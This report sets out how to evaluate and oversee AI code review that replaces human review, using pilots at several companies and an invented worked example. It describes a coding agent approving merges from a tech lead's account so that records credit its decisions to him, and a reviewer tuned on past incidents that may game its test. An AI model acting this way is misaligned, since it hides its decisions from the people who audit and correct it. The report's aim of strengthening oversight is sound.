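At Vercel, 671 low-risk changes skipped human review, and developers later reverted (undid) none of them. They reverted 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people did review. This difference could easily be due to chance, and changes were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Engineers could still ask for a review and may have done so when they were less sure of a change. The human baseline was also weak, since people had previously approved more than half of all changes without commenting.

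Counting reverts misses faults that nobody notices and faults that someone fixes with a new change instead of undoing the old one.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger numbers for RADAR, a system that had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released over 331,000. Changes that RADAR reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and led to production incidents (failures in live services) at a fiftieth of the rate.

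But RADAR is designed to select safe changes, so the changes it selects would have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes then include 40% of those that cause incidents, so a flagged change is more than 13 times as likely to cause one. Selection alone could therefore explain much of the difference. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. To compare the AI with people, Meta would need to send a random sample of the eligible changes to human reviewers.

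The practice is spreading despite this gap in the evidence. According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), a similar system can now approve changes from the maintainers of PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

Growth in volume can also make results look better than they are. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a classifier at Anthropic that decides whether zero, one or two people must approve a change. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes.

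### The decision record

The invented company should write down its decision in enough detail that someone else could check the reasoning and tell when the decision no longer applies.

| Entry | The company's record |
|---|---|
| Comparator | The developers who now review the agent's changes, tested during ordinary work |
| Error types and costs | Logic fault 1, misread requirement 5, security fault 40 |
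| Margin | At most 5% more harm than the current review (a limit of 1,181), and at most 18 missed security faults a year |
| Conditional miss rates | AI alone: 30%, 80% and 60%. AI and developer together: 28% of misread requirements and 45% of security faults |
| Decision | The AI checks everything, and developers also review changes that touch requirements or security |
| Assumption to check | The classifier sends all such changes to a developer |
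| Remaining risk | About 182 faults a year, including 13 or 14 security faults, with a harm of 843 |
| Who accepts the risk | The heads of engineering and security, by name |
| Versions covered | The agent, the checker, its instructions and the classifier |

The AI alone fails because its harm of 1,335 is over the limit. If the company had set the margin on the number of faults instead, the AI would have passed, with 249 against the reviewers' 279.

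The record should also give the uncertainty in each miss rate. If the company tested the AI on only 30 of the agent's security errors and it missed 18, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 42% to 75%. That uncertainty alone would put the AI's total harm anywhere from about 1,120 to 1,520. The company would need to test the AI on more security errors to be confident that AI review alone fails.

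The people who would have to answer for a serious failure should be the ones who accept the remaining risk. A manager whose budget benefits from dropping the review shouldn't be the only one to sign off.

*Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes how Rewind, a company that backs up other companies' data, assessed the risks of its own AI reviewer. Rewind listed 13 ways the reviewer could fail, including a model upgrade that makes its judgement worse, and rated the likelihood and impact of each. It then accepted the high-impact risks in writing, naming a safeguard for each. It judged all 13 risks to be low or minimal after these precautions. For the high-impact risks, North argues that several independent safeguards would have to fail at once. A company that relies on this argument should test it, because safeguards that use the same model can fail together.

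The company also needs a record of who approved each change. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated article, covers a paper by Adam Manji, the technical lead at the startup Bashi AI. Of 263 merges that required a second person's approval, 71 rested only on an approval that a coding agent had submitted from Manji's account. GitHub recorded those approvals as Manji's, and he had not noted which ones the agent decided. An evaluator using such records to measure human review could count the agent's decisions as a person's.

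A course by Anthropic warns that GitHub can also count a bot's approval towards the number of approvals a change requires. The course recommends requiring approval from designated code owners, making sure those owners are people, and keeping their login details away from agents. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a simpler precaution, labelling and logging every AI approval so that auditors can find it. Such records seem uncommon, since only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

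### Auditing changes that passed

Once the new arrangement is running, the company should regularly take a random sample of the changes that passed and have people examine them closely. If auditors choose changes that look suspicious, they may find more faults, but they can't use the result to estimate how many faults there are overall.

Suppose the auditors examine 300 changes and find no security faults. If a share *r* of all passed changes had such a fault, the chance of finding none would be

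(1 − *r*)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 1%. A quick way to get this limit is to divide 3 by the number of changes examined.

An upper limit of 1% is not very reassuring, because 1% of 10,000 changes is 100, more than three times the number of security faults the agent makes in a year. Even if all 30 faults got through, a sample of 300 changes would contain none of them about 41% of the time. To show that no more get through than under the current review (18 in 10,000), the auditors would need to examine about 1,700 changes without finding a security fault.

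The calculation also assumes that auditors find every fault in the sample. In the invented company, developers miss 75% of the security faults that the AI has missed (45% out of 60%). If they audit no more carefully than they do an ordinary review, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 4%. Experts would miss at most a third of those faults, so the limit would be at most 1.5%. The company should use experts for the audit and give them extra time.

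Published pilots have the same problem with small samples. Intercom reverted none of the just over 100 AI-approved changes in its pilot, but that result is compatible with a revert rate of up to about 3%, more than five times the 0.53% that Intercom reports for its AI-written backend code. Vercel's 671 changes without a revert give a tighter limit of 0.6%, which is below the 1% that Vercel had set as its safety threshold.

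Agreement with human reviewers is a weaker test. North reports that Rewind let its AI reviewer make decisions only after a trial period in which it had to agree with people at least 90% of the time. If reviewers in the invented company raise no false alarms, they approve all 9,400 sound changes and 279 faulty ones. An AI that approved everything without reading it would therefore agree with them on 97% of changes. The company should instead measure how often the AI objects to the changes that people reject.

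A company could also use a different model to find changes for its experts to examine, alongside the random sample. The developer paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, had other companies' models review changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of 51 reviews, the second model found at least one serious bug that Claude then confirmed. These results don't give Claude's miss rate, because nobody knows how many serious bugs it had caught. The 44 serious bugs found also came from only about 10 changes, and some were new bugs that paddo had added after Claude's review.

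### Planted errors and past incidents

Since security faults are too rare for a random audit to measure, the company also needs to plant some. CodeAnt AI, which sells AI code review, recommends adding 20 to 30 known vulnerabilities to a test copy of the program. If the AI missed 12 of 30, its miss rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to 58%. A test this small would reveal a large drop in performance but not a modest one. The planted errors should be ones that the company's own agent has made.

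CodeAnt AI also suggests having senior engineers re-review 25 changes in depth. At the invented company's fault rate, 25 random changes would contain only one or two faults of any kind.

Another method is to run the checker on the changes that caused past incidents. *The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind its past incidents. This figure can't be used to compare the checker with human reviewers, because the bugs that human reviewers caught never became incidents.

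Past incidents are better for comparing one version of a checker with the next. paddo describes how Anthropic turns each incident into a test for its AI reviewer and adopts a new prompt, tool or model only if the score improves. A company that does this should keep some incidents out of its tuning set. Otherwise the reviewer could get better at recognising old incidents without getting better at finding new faults.

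The company should also record how long it took to discover each defect. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a proposal for AI developers to examine how people and AI had reviewed each defect, and to track defect rates and time to discovery by severity. They point out that these measures reveal a problem only after it has occurred, so the measures can supplement the other audits but not replace them.

### When to repeat the comparison

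The company's decision depends on measurements that can go out of date, so the company should decide in advance which events require a new test and how much of the original comparison to repeat.

| Event | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| A new model writes the changes | The number of faults of each type, and every checker's miss rates on the new agent's errors |
| The checker gets a new model, instructions or tools | The AI's miss rates and the joint miss rates, using errors already collected |
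| The classifier or its rules change | The share of risky changes that reach a developer |
| Reviewers become more rushed or less practised | The developers' miss rates and the joint miss rates |
| The agent starts on a different kind of work | The number and cost of each type of fault, and the miss rates |
| An audit finds more faults than expected | Whichever part of the process let them through |

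A single security fault in an audit of 300 changes shouldn't trigger a new test, though someone should investigate it. If 13 or 14 in every 10,000 changes have such a fault, an audit that catches every fault would find at least one about a third of the time. It would find two or more only about 6% of the time, so two is a reasonable trigger.

Before starting the experiment, Vercel decided to end it if the revert rate rose above 5.1%, three times the usual rate, or if the team turned against it. A threefold rise is a lenient limit for a company whose faults can expose customers' data. At Meta, automated sources of AI-written changes must go 60 days without a production incident, with few reverts and a minimum number of released changes, before RADAR can approve their work. The minimum matters because 60 days without an incident means little if a source made only ten changes. Adams and colleagues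 add that Meta permanently blocks some sources that have caused incidents.

Human reviewers' skills are the easiest of these to overlook. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI use made developers learning a new programming library worse at reading and debugging code. Developers who let AI write and check most of their code may therefore become worse at reviewing the changes they still see.

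Fewer reviews could also help reviewers concentrate. After Vercel's change, the average reviewer's workload fell from 13 changes a week to just over 5, and the share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Some of this rise may have come from the new warning labels. The result is also short-term, and a loss of skill could take years to appear.

In the invented company, the mixed arrangement would lose its whole advantage if the joint miss rates rose to 45% for misread requirements and 60% for security faults. The harm would then be 1,125, the same as under the original review. The company should compare any new result with that original figure, not with the results of reviewers who have since lost their skills.

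Some changes happen unannounced, so the company should also schedule the next review. Rewind holds a formal review every quarter, covering revert rates, incidents linked to AI approvals, how often people overrode the AI, and a sample of the AI's comments.
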